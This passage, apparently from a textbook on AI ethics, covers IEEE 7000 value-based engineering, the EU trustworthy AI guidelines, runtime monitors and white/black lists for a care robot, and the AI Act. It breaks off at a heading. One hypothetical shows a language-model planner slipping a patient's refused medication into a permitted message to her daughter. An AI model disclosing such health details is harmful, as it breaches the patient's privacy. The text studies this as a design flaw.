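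The team next examines each core value more closely, using law and expert literature to add qualities that the stakeholders missed. For privacy, they add a patient's right under data protection law to take their data elsewhere. The team then turns each value quality into one or more ethical value requirements for the organisation or the technology. For informed consent, TM would have to describe its data processing in terms patients understand, obtain voluntary consent, make it easy to decline, and prevent patients from agreeing to things they don't understand.

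The output is a numbered register that links each requirement to its value quality and core value. The five requirements that Spiekermann and Winkler list under equality are all organisational. TM would first need specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, since otherwise its database would only list doctors those patients could not see.

**Designing against ethical risks.** Engineers then ask what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement, and add a control against every realistic threat. If a failure could break the law or endanger someone's life or health, they follow a stricter procedure. For the confidentiality of TM's health records, they would first work out how badly a leak would hurt patients, then list the likely attacks and choose controls strong enough for that level of harm. For lesser risks, they can do a lighter version of this analysis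 within the company's usual cycle of prototypes and user tests. Both versions produce control requirements, which engineers combine with the ordinary functional requirements.

In a risk analysis of the care robot's duty to notify the nurse, engineers would consider what happens if the home's internet connection fails, and they might add a second connection over the mobile network.

The standard includes a separate process for managing transparency. In value-based engineering, the register also records which stakeholders took part and where they disagreed. Executives sign the value priorities, and engineers sign for the level of risk they accept. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that signing encourages people to take care, and that a refusal to sign is a useful warning. They contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build software that cheated emissions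 tests.

TM never became a finished product. The researchers presented their ethical findings a year into the project, and the chief executive did not want to hear that competition and distrust among doctors could undermine his idea. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then gave up the ranking.

The case suggests that the method can uncover a serious problem early. It is weaker evidence that the method changes what a company does, since the warning had little effect until the doctors refused. A few ordinary interviews might also have revealed that the doctors disliked being ranked. The people who report the case invented the method, and for the later stages they mostly describe what TM would have needed to do.

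### How the chain differs from the values hierarchy

Value-based engineering has roughly one level more than van de Poel's hierarchy. Spiekermann and Winkler's discussion of equality fills the levels as follows, with the requirement worded here for illustration:

| Values hierarchy | Value-based engineering | Telemedicine example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Core value | Equality |
| No separate level | Value quality | No loss of care through biased information |
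| Norm | Ethical value requirement | TM's doctors must give insured and uninsured patients the same care |
| Design requirement | Value disposition | The doctor's screen does not show insurance status |

A "value disposition" is a feature that lets people experience a value when they use the system. The term is Scheler's and also appears in the standard's abstract.

The extra level is useful when a value is as broad as equality, but value-based engineering differs more from van de Poel's hierarchy at the start and end of the process. It requires the team to consider not building the product at all, which the hierarchy does not cover. It also continues past the design requirements to cover threats, controls and monitoring once the system is in use.

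Van de Poel's check on each link is still necessary, because a numbering system records that requirement 1.1.3 belongs to equality but not whether meeting it would make the service more equal. A team could also complete every row of the register and still leave out a requirement that matters as much to a value as the nest does to a hen's welfare.

EAD's committee on embedding values starts from a community's norms. Spiekermann and Winkler prefer to start from values because powerful people can impose bad norms, such as a norm of total transparency that lets a government watch its citizens. Starting from values makes it easier to criticise a norm, but it leaves the programming to someone else.

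The standard has the same limit. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness and privacy. A team building a care robot could follow all five processes and produce excellent requirements, but still lack a method for making a learning system meet them.

Two other standards from the P7000 series apply more directly to agents. IEEE 7001-2021 defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. At one of the higher levels for users, a patient could ask the care robot why it had just called the nurse. IEEE 7007-2021 provides ontologies for robots, which are formal vocabularies that define concepts such as "norm" and "violation" and how they relate. With a shared vocabulary, the robot and the pill dispenser could interpret a norm in the same way.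 Both standards are approved and due for review by 2031, since IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years.

### Tests on students and professional engineers

Researchers have tested several ethics methods on people who build software, though none of the following experiments tested the full IEEE 7000 process. In the oldest, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) studied the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, many adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. In each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

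All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version of it. The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals.

The code may still have a modest effect, which the samples were too small to rule out. In the scenario about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who had not seen it. Among professionals, the figures were 15 of 49 and 22 of 56. Gaps like these can easily arise by chance across 11 scenarios. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement, because nearly every student already refused, for example, to take confidential data home. Because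 the control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, the experiment measured only what the code added to that message.

One scenario in McNamara and colleagues' study resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and 19 students mentioned the scandal afterwards. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas some of the other students had. The researchers suggest that well-known news stories may influence developers more than principles do. But the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

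Unlike a code of ethics, a method gives people steps to carry out. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) tested RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method for ethical decisions that two authors had devised for teaching business ethics. The paper borrows the title *Ethically Aligned Design* from IEEE's guidelines, but RESOLVEDD is not part of them. Five teams of four or five bachelor's students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland had to use the method while they developed a concept and prototype for a futuristic product.

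The teams disliked the method. They cared more about whether their products would be useful, and they doubted that anyone would need the documents they had to write. But the documents did record each decision and the reasons for it. The teams also began to reflect on their own responsibility, mostly in group discussions that they had added to the method. Accountability did not improve. Some teams said that they could not be accountable for a mere prototype, and some passed responsibility on to the user.

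Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible, even when they use it unwillingly. The study can't support such a strong claim, because it had no comparison group that worked without the tool. They also conclude that the benefit ends when the outside pressure stops. That is plausible given the teams' attitudes, but the study did not follow the teams after the course. The finding about the paper trail is the most secure and the most relevant to IEEE 7000, which relies heavily on documentation.

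In the experiment closest to the standard's elicitation stage, *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the three ethical questions with product roadmapping, the usual way companies plan features around technology and the market. Participants analysed a smart teddy bear, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. With the ethical questions, they produced more than three times as many ideas about values as with roadmapping. These ideas were more varied and original, and participants considered harms to a wider range of people.

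This is good evidence that the questions help people notice values. Some of the increase may come simply from answering several pointed questions, though, and an equally long list of questions without any moral theory might be a fairer comparison. In an earlier study, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), the same researchers doubted that the lists of principles companies publish can capture a technology's wide-ranging ethical implications. The increase supports that doubt.

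Having more ideas did not make the participants more critical. Bednar, in a dissertation on this research, found that they stayed optimistic about the products and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down themselves. TM's chief executive reacted in much the same way. It seems easier to get people to list harms than to act on the list, so the ranking and the signatures may matter more than the elicitation, although they have the least experimental evidence.

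### Recent work with chatbots and coding agents

These experiments predate the spread of AI agents into everyday work. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025), Spiekermann's group applied the standard's ideas to a careers chatbot that a European public employment service had built on ChatGPT. The public had criticised the chatbot for false information and gender bias soon after its launch in early 2024.

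The researchers started with 16,908 conversations from two months and narrowed them down to 187 in which users revealed something sensitive, such as an illness or money trouble. These contained 593 chatbot replies. A team familiar with IEEE 7000 derived nine core values from sample conversations, including truthfulness, courtesy and "attentivity", or keeping track of what the user has said. The coders then recorded 32 kinds of failure. Failures of attentivity were the most common, affecting about 26% of cases, and failures of clarity the least common, at about 6%. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach.

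The standard's vocabulary helped to diagnose problems. Motnikar and colleagues divided the complaint about gender bias into several faults, such as assuming that a user interested in nursing was a woman. Engineers can work on a specific fault more easily than on "bias". They also note that different faults may need different repairs. For example, a wrong address may come from an outdated database, and an over-familiar tone may come from the instructions to the model.

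The nine values include neither fairness nor privacy, although the public had complained about bias and users had disclosed their health problems. The researchers looked only at the chatbot's replies, which would not reveal a flaw in how the service stores health data. They also did the work themselves, after the launch, and did not test whether their findings led to a better chatbot. The study therefore shows what experts can do with the standard's concepts, but gives little evidence of how ordinary engineers would use the process.

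Other teams that build chatbots seem to work by trial and error and rarely use design processes from the academic literature, according to earlier research cited in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024). The paper's toolkit of cards and canvases helps such teams design with users. Sadek et al. propose to evaluate it by interviewing workshop participants and surveying the chatbot's intended users.

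Some developers now write values directly into instructions for AI agents. Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, with instructions for AI coding agents on how to work on the project. In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) searched for files with ethical content, inspected 25 projects and chose six as examples. In one, the developer told the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI". In another, the developer listed names from different ethnic backgrounds and told the agent to check whether equally qualified people got different results.

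In value-based engineering terms, the first developer stated only the core value, while the second wrote something an engineer can test. Neither needed a standard to do this. Treude and colleagues picked the examples for their ethical content, so the examples can't show how common the practice is. It is also still unknown whether the agents obey such instructions.

### What a process standard can and cannot supply

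The best-known argument that ethics guidelines will not be enough comes from Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he observed that AI guidelines were converging on principles much like those of medical ethics. Medicine can make such principles work, he argued, because it has four things that AI development lacks:

- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies that answer to shareholders.
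- **Professional history and norms.** Medicine has had centuries to work out what makes a good doctor, while AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
- **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and long experience with difficult cases.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor can lose their licence or face a malpractice suit.

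IEEE 7000 contributes most to the third condition because it gives a company steps for turning a vague value into a requirement with a named owner. The experiments don't establish whether the method is "proven", since they measured ideas, attitudes and documents rather than the effects of finished products. Those effects are also hard to measure. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend collecting users' experiences and counting how many core values a team has addressed, but that count would mainly measure the team's effort.

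The standard can also help with accountability. After a leak of health records, an investigator could look up in the register who set the privacy requirement and who accepted the risk. But the standard gives the investigator no legal right to see the register and gives patients no way to claim compensation. ISO/IEC/IEEE calls its use "wholly voluntary" and warns that following it is not the same as complying with the law. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) also classes the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary and centred on developers, and as only partly covering what happens after deployment.

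It does little for the other two conditions. A signed mission statement may express a common aim, but it does not oblige the company to put patients before investors. TM, which had a budget for five people, was still considering selling its patients' diagnosis data. Professional norms may develop if enough engineers work with value experts, but that would take years. Spiekermann and Winkler cite research in which 40% of engineers did not feel responsible for the privacy and security of their systems.

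Defenders of the standard can reply that Mittelstadt himself wanted companies to treat ethics as a continuing process and to put more responsibility on organisations than on individual developers. IEEE 7000 fits both recommendations. They could also point to product safety as an alternative model to medicine. Engineers who design toasters have no fiduciary duty to users, yet toasters are fairly safe because technical standards work together with product liability and market regulation.

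That reply is good, but it depends on legal backing. Where that is missing, a hospital could partly make up for it by buying a care robot only if the manufacturer hands over its value register and accepts liability for breaches of the requirements in it.

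## How the EU guidelines turn values into constraints on an agent

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) starts from the fundamental rights in the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as dignity, freedom and equality, whereas the IEEE committee on embedding values started from a community's norms. The EU group used these rights to develop ethical principles, then requirements for AI systems, and finally a list of questions that developers can ask about a particular product. The guidelines were voluntary for developers, but the rights already bound the EU and its member states.

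### From fundamental rights to a list of questions

The group illustrated the upper levels with the example of informed consent. Every human being has dignity, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. Informed consent puts autonomy into practice, because nobody can choose freely whether to use an AI system without knowing enough about it.

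The draft calls informed consent a "value" and puts values below principles. Van de Poel's hierarchy puts values at the top, so the draft appears to reverse his order. The group conceded that values may often come before rights and principles. Informed consent is closer to what van de Poel calls a norm, since it spells out what respect for autonomy involves.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in a footnote that it drew on van de Poel's framework for translating values into design requirements, and cited his 2013 paper. It summarized the framework as two phases, specifying values and then making them operational. The footnote is the clearest evidence that design for values reached the EU guidelines, but it shows only that the group borrowed the general idea. The draft does not include van de Poel's test of whether meeting a requirement counts as respecting the value it is meant to serve.

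Some members also knew these methods from their own work. The agent researcher Virginia Dignum had run the Delft Design for Values Institute, and Aimee van Wynsberghe of Delft had adapted value sensitive design to care robots.

The draft's five principles came from AI4People, a research and policy project that started in February 2018. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi was one of its founders. According to the AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), the project aimed to shape the EU debate on AI ethics and prompt European institutions to act.

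According to the expert group's draft, AI4People surveyed nine principles from the Commission's ethics advisers and 36 from other bodies. It sorted them under four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medicine: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. It added a fifth, explicability, which covers understanding how a system works and holding someone accountable for it. So the likeness to medical ethics that Mittelstadt observed in AI guidelines was deliberate in this case.

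The AI4People survey of principles included version 2 of EAD, so IEEE's general principles reached the EU draft through AI4People. Four of the 13 researchers who signed the AI4People paper were also in the expert group: Floridi, Dignum, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Raja Chatila, whom the draft lists as a member from IEEE's initiative. But a survey of principles could pass on only IEEE's headings, and the embedding committee's three-step procedure does not appear in the draft.

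### What changed between the draft and the final text

The group received over 500 comments on its draft in six weeks. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, describes the revision in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

The final text of April 2019 has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped beneficence after one of its most heated disputes. Smuha reports that opinions often did not divide between industry and civil society. The omission weakens the requirements on developers, because a care robot that does nothing useful but hurts nobody would satisfy a duty to prevent harm but not a duty to do good.

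The ten requirements became seven, mostly through mergers:

| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
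| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The one new heading, societal and environmental well-being, restores some of what the draft had placed under beneficence, including sustainability and support for democracy.

Commenters also complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, which might let a company treat its legal duties as optional. A small legal task force went through the text to separate the two. The draft gave trustworthy AI two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The final version has three: lawful, ethical and robust.

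The final text added a passage on conflicts between principles. In the draft, the group had written that there was "no set way" to handle them, and had suggested returning to the underlying rights and consulting an ethics expert. Under the final text, developers should reason about each trade-off and document it. In a part Smuha quotes, the group adds that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Unlike van de Poel's hierarchy, this process can therefore end in a decision not to build. But the developer, who has usually invested in the product by then, decides whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

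The group had also promised to tailor its questions to four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. It ran out of time. Its 52 members had nine months to write the guidelines and were also working on a second report.

### The chain beside the values hierarchy

For the care robot's handling of a refused tablet, one path through the EU guidelines might look like this:

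| EU guidelines | Nearest level in the values hierarchy | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental right: respect for private life | Value | The patient's privacy |
| Principle: prevention of harm | Value | Nobody should be able to use news about her health against her |
| Requirement: privacy and data governance | Norm | News of a refusal may reach only people she has approved |
| Assessment question: how can users revoke consent? | None | She can remove a recipient at any time |
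| Left to the developer | Design requirement | The robot checks the list of recipients before each message |

Van de Poel leaves open where the values at the top of the chain come from, while the group's guidelines base them on rights that European states have already accepted. In *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief for the think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019) approve of this choice because court rulings on the rights can then help interpret the principles.

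The draft is weaker at its most specific level, the questions. These include whether a self-learning system has a "stop button", who is accountable if things go wrong, and how the developer measures accuracy. None sets a threshold like those for hen cages. A manufacturer could answer the accuracy question by naming any measure it chose.

Gasparotti and Hoffmann call the guidelines "too general and vague to be implemented directly", though a useful first step. They think the lack of a safety standard encourages companies to play down their risks to meet minimal standards of their own. They also doubt that "societal well-being" gives clear guidance. Under the assessment list, developers should counteract job losses, but software that interviews applicants more fairly than people do might put some personnel managers out of work.

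The EU's hen directive covers one species, but the guidelines cover everything from song recommendations to medical treatment, so the group could not have chosen a single number that suited them all. This makes the loss of the four tailored lists more serious, because thresholds would naturally have gone there.

### Values-by-design

The High-Level Expert Group on AI listed "values-by-design" among its technical methods. The term refers to methods that provide "precise and explicit links" between abstract principles and specific implementation decisions. The group gave privacy-by-design and security-by-design as established examples. It also said that a company should identify a system's ethical effects, and the rules the system must comply with, from the beginning.

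The guidelines come closest to the values hierarchy here. If the care robot's code contains a ten-minute timer, an inspector should be able to trace the timer to the duty to notify the nurse, and that duty to the prevention of harm.

The draft adds that legal rules or societal norms should justify the links. Van de Poel's test is different, so a link can meet one standard but not the other. Suppose the designers took the ten minutes from a hospital's rulebook. The figure would have a respectable source, but if missing a drug becomes dangerous for one patient after five minutes, a robot that follows the rule would still fail to protect her health.

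The expert group named the links a developer should have but gave no steps for making them. IEEE 7000, published two years later, provides such steps, and a developer could record the result in its value register. The European Commission's guidance for research projects, *Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the expert group's work.

### Rules to follow, behaviour to avoid and a separate monitor

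The group's next method is to build the requirements into the software's architecture, meaning its main parts and how they work together. Engineers should translate the requirements into procedures, or into constraints on procedures, within that architecture. The final text describes a "white list" of rules that the system should always follow and a "black list" of behaviours or states that it should always avoid. Developers can mix the two or use mathematical proofs about the system's behaviour. A separate process can monitor compliance while the system runs.

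In the guidelines, the white list holds obligations and the black list holds prohibitions. This differs from computer security, where a white list usually contains the actions a program may take and the computer blocks everything else. The guidelines have no list for permissions, so the designers must decide separately what the robot may do when neither list mentions an action.

For the care robot, the lists might contain:

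- **White list:** notify the nurse within ten minutes when the patient refuses a critical dose; explain what the tablet is for after any refusal.
- **Black list:** send medical news to someone the patient has not approved; repeat a reminder more than once; threaten the patient.

A separate monitor is useful because a fault in the robot's planning software would not automatically disable the monitor. It can also be a much smaller program, which engineers can test more thoroughly. IEEE's First Edition recommends a similar fail-safe for an agent's strictest norms.

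The two lists need different kinds of monitoring. The monitor can block a forbidden message before it leaves the robot. A missed duty is harder to catch, because the robot has not yet broken the rule at minute nine, and by minute eleven it is too late to step in. The monitor should warn the planning software at, say, minute five, and send the message itself if the robot has not done so by minute nine. It also needs its own way to detect that the patient has refused, because if it relies on the robot for this, it will repeat the robot's mistakes.

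### The care robot senses, plans and acts

The final guidelines apply the constraints to a "sense-plan-act" cycle, a standard model in robotics and AI of an agent that repeats these three steps as its surroundings change. The definition of AI in the group's draft follows almost the same sequence, from perceiving an environment to deciding on the best action. So the part of the guidelines on architecture treats an AI system as an agent, although the group rarely used that word.

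In the draft, the group asked engineers to build ethical requirements in at the "sense" level so that the system could form plans that respect them. In a passage on testing, it also asked them to compare the commands sent to the "acting-module" with the policies defined earlier. The final text is clearer and puts constraints at the sensing, planning and acting steps.

At the sense step, the system must recognise everything in its surroundings that is relevant to the requirements. For the care robot, this includes whether the patient has refused, whether the dose is critical, who is on her list of recipients and whether a visitor is in the room. Critical doses are easy to recognise because the doctor's schedule marks them. It is much harder to tell from a camera that she has hidden the tablet under a napkin, or that she is too confused tonight for her refusal to count as competent.

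At the plan step, the robot may consider only plans that meet the requirements. If *P* is the set of plans it can think of, the permitted set is

*A* = {*p* in *P* : *p* fulfils every duty on the white list and includes nothing on the black list}.

Suppose the robot has four plans after the patient refuses a critical dose. It could remind her a third time, call her daughter, notify the nurse, or explain the tablet's purpose and then notify the nurse. The third reminder is on the black list, and so is the call if she has not approved her daughter as a contact. Notifying the nurse without explaining the tablet's purpose leaves out a duty, so only the fourth plan remains.

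Now suppose the patient has removed the nurse from her list of approved people. The fourth plan breaks the privacy rule, and every plan that respects the rule fails to notify the nurse as required, so *A* is empty. The guidelines do not specify what an agent should do when no plan complies. Doing nothing is also a plan, and it breaks the white list. The draft's requirement of robustness suggests a fallback in which the system asks a human operator before it continues, but the patient has not approved the operator to learn of the refusal either. The passage on trade-offs can guide designers but not a robot already in use, so the designers have to rank the two rules beforehand or ask the patient when she changes the setting.

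At the act step, the system should carry out only behaviour that meets the requirements. Just before the robot sends a message, a small program could check the recipient against the current list. This could catch cases where the patient has changed the list since the planning step, or where the planner has confused two people with the same surname.

### Where the scheme fails for learned systems

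The three steps depend on one another, and the first is often the weakest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the robot's learned vision system overlooks 2% of hidden tablets. In 1,000 cases it would miss 20, and the nurse would not be told about them. The planner and the final check could both work perfectly and still miss these cases, because the vision system's output would indicate that the patients had taken their medicine. Under the guidelines, engineers should build a system that recognises everything relevant. They can get closer to that goal with a system that learned from examples, but no rule can guarantee that they reach it.

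Learning can also remove planning as a separate step. An engineer might train one neural network to turn camera images and sound directly into speech and movement. The network would have no list of candidate plans to filter, and its behaviour would depend on millions of numbers, none of which corresponds on its own to a duty or a prohibition.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI described its architecture as generic and wrote in its draft that most AI systems might implement it only in part. The final text describes it as an imperfect description of most systems. The draft also warned that it is hard to find clear reasons for a neural network's decisions, and that a small change in the data can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. It added that traditional testing is not enough and that testing should continue after deployment. These warnings are fair, but the group did not connect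 them with the lists, so a reader could conclude that a black list works equally well for a hand-written planner and a neural network.

Constraints at the act step would survive best if the care robot's planner were a language model. Sending a message would still require a call to another program, which could block unapproved recipients but could not easily check the content. A model allowed to send the daughter a good-night message could add that her mother "had a difficult evening with her tablets". The recipient and the type of message are both permitted, but the sentence reveals that the mother refused her medication.

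A footnote in the draft divides autonomous systems into five levels and shows how far the group thought explicit rules could go. A fourth-level machine works from its own model of the world and might act on a "deontic" ethical model, made up of obligations and prohibitions. A fifth-level machine would have to understand rules and conventions, and the group doubted that logic could support full moral judgement because "second order or modal logics are undecidable". A logic is undecidable if no program can always work out whether a statement follows from the rules. The group's claim is too sweeping, because deontic logic is a kind of modal logic and its standard propositional form is decidable. For a care robot with forty norms, working out what the norms imply would be easier than telling whether the patient has refused.

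### The pilot and ALTAI

Since the group had not managed to test its assessment list, it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations gave feedback through an online survey, in-depth interviews and a public forum, the European AI Alliance. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said that more than 350 organisations had taken part in the pilot.

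The group published the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. Developers and organisations that deploy AI use it to assess themselves against the seven requirements. They don't have to show anyone their answers, whereas the first version of EAD called for third-party checks. A manufacturer that overestimates how well its care robot protects privacy will probably do the same in ALTAI.

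Many organisations were willing to try the list in the pilot, but that is not evidence that any of them changed a product. The European Commission's guidelines page gives no figures for how many have used ALTAI since. Developers who fill in a voluntary checklist may be more motivated than Vakkuri's students, who had to use their method, but they are also the developers most likely to have cared about ethics already.

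### Was it "ethics washing"?

The harshest criticism came from a member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, who attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article on their release. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his broader charge of "ethics washing", that companies hoping to profit from AI cultivate ethical debates to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation.

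The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* contains extracts from Metzinger's article, which called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that reliable AI would make an unscrupulous company more effective at behaving badly. Yet he considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes his praise for their basis in European fundamental rights. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, and shared his disappointment.

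Metzinger's most specific complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that developers should never pursue. Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for a March 2019 event at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* connects this with the makeup of the group, in which 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations and only four were experts in ethics.

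The public draft supports him in part. It already used the milder heading "critical concerns", so the group had dropped the stronger term before the consultation began. The draft is also inconsistent on citizen scoring, in which a government rates people's general conduct. In the chapter on rights, the group wrote that citizens should "never" be subject to systematic scoring by government. A few pages later, the group wrote only that large-scale scoring "endangers" their freedom, "especially" when authorities use it disproportionately.

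His claim that nothing non-negotiable remained in the final text goes too far, because the text does not allow human dignity to be balanced against anything else. But a developer can't test a product against dignity as easily as against a ban on citizen scoring, so "never violate the patient's dignity" would be a poor entry on the care robot's black list.

Smuha gives several arguments against the charge that the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted law were blaming the wrong body. Existing EU law already applied to AI, and nobody had announced a pause in new legislation. A group that wanted to prevent regulation would also have been unlikely to ask for it, yet in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same experts published recommendations urging the EU to consider binding rules for the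 critical concerns and mandatory traceability and auditing for systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

She also points out that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. But a faction could still hold out against a ban until the others softened it. The rules did allow a vote if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. According to Smuha, every member signed, including Metzinger. That weakens the suggestion that industry captured the process, although a member may sign a compromise simply because the alternative is worse.

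The group added a paragraph explaining that "trustworthiness" referred to the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine. This corrects the conceptual mistake but doesn't resolve Metzinger's worry about unscrupulous companies, which can fill in the assessment list just as well as honest ones.

Industry members defended the process too. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), the trade association's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, praised the group's diversity and the decision to test its list in practice. She had helped lead work on that list, so her approval is no more independent than Smuha's. But two of the group's ethicists said in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its 2020 White Paper on AI.

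### What the AI Act took over

The Commission proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. If the companies in the expert group hoped that ethics guidelines would prevent regulation, that did not happen. It is harder to tell whether the guidelines delayed regulation, since the two years between the guidelines and the proposal are a normal time for the Commission to prepare a major law.

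Recital 27 of the Act refers to the guidelines by name and lists all seven requirements, which it calls "non-binding ethical principles". A recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duties of its own. This one encourages developers to apply the principles in the design of AI models where possible, and makes them a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The binding articles cover some of the same ground for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in medicine, employment and policing:

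| Requirement in the guidelines | Main binding duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training and test data (Article 10); privacy remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
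| Transparency | Automatic logs and instructions for use (Articles 12 and 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10), with no general duty of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None; left to voluntary codes (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Technical documentation and quality management (Articles 11 and 17) |

In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission stated that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines. The similarity between the two would be weak evidence of influence on its own, because European product safety law has long required risk management and documentation.

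The Act also turned some of the draft's critical concerns into law. It bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Some of Metzinger's red lines thus became law five years later. Autonomous weapons, another of the draft's concerns, fall outside the Act because it exempts military systems.

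The AI Act took over the guidelines' headings and some of their content, but little of the group's method for turning values into code. No article requires white lists, black lists or constraints on a sense-plan-act cycle, and manufacturers need not document how each design decision relates to a value. The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the engineering to technical standards.

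The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. A care robot that counts as a medical device may well belong to the later group. If so, its manufacturer could treat all seven requirements as voluntary until August 2028, except for what medical device and data protection law already require.

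## European research funding and responsible AI programmes

Researchers can encounter the EU guidelines in a grant application long before the AI Act's postponed duties apply to anything they build. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires applicants to explain how they will handle the ethical problems of any AI in their projects. Funders have also paid for programmes on trustworthy or "value-aware" AI. Application rules mostly affect how researchers carry out a project they have already chosen, whereas a dedicated programme can change what they choose to study.

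### From the EU guidelines to Ethics by Design

Horizon Europe's advice on developing AI is called Ethics by Design and grew out of two EU-funded research projects. SHERPA studied the ethics of AI and other "smart information systems", and SIENNA covered AI, genetics and human enhancement. According to SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, researchers in EU programmes lacked ethical awareness and had little guidance on issues specific to AI, so the EU risked funding systems that damaged human rights. SHERPA recommended that the Commission provide guidelines and training.

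SIENNA adjusted its plans after consulting stakeholders. Resseguier, Brey and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* that stakeholders said AI had enough high-level principles and asked for practical, detailed advice. The team therefore built a method for developers from the EU expert group's requirements and SHERPA's earlier guidelines.

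Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, and Brandt Dainow of the IEEE 7000 working group wrote the version for Horizon Europe, which the European Commission issued in November 2021. They name the EU expert group as their main source and list IEEE in a footnote among the bodies whose values they drew on. The link to design for values is looser. *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a SHERPA report by Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), places the method in the same broad group as value sensitive design.

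Jansen and colleagues also point out that "ethics by design" has two meanings. It can mean giving an agent the ability to reason about the ethics of its own decisions, which is how they read a 2018 paper by Virginia Dignum and others. It can also mean building ethical principles into the way people develop a system. Horizon Europe uses the phrase in the second sense, so agent researchers can use its guidance to learn how to run a project responsibly, but not how to make a robot reason about a norm.

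### The procedure

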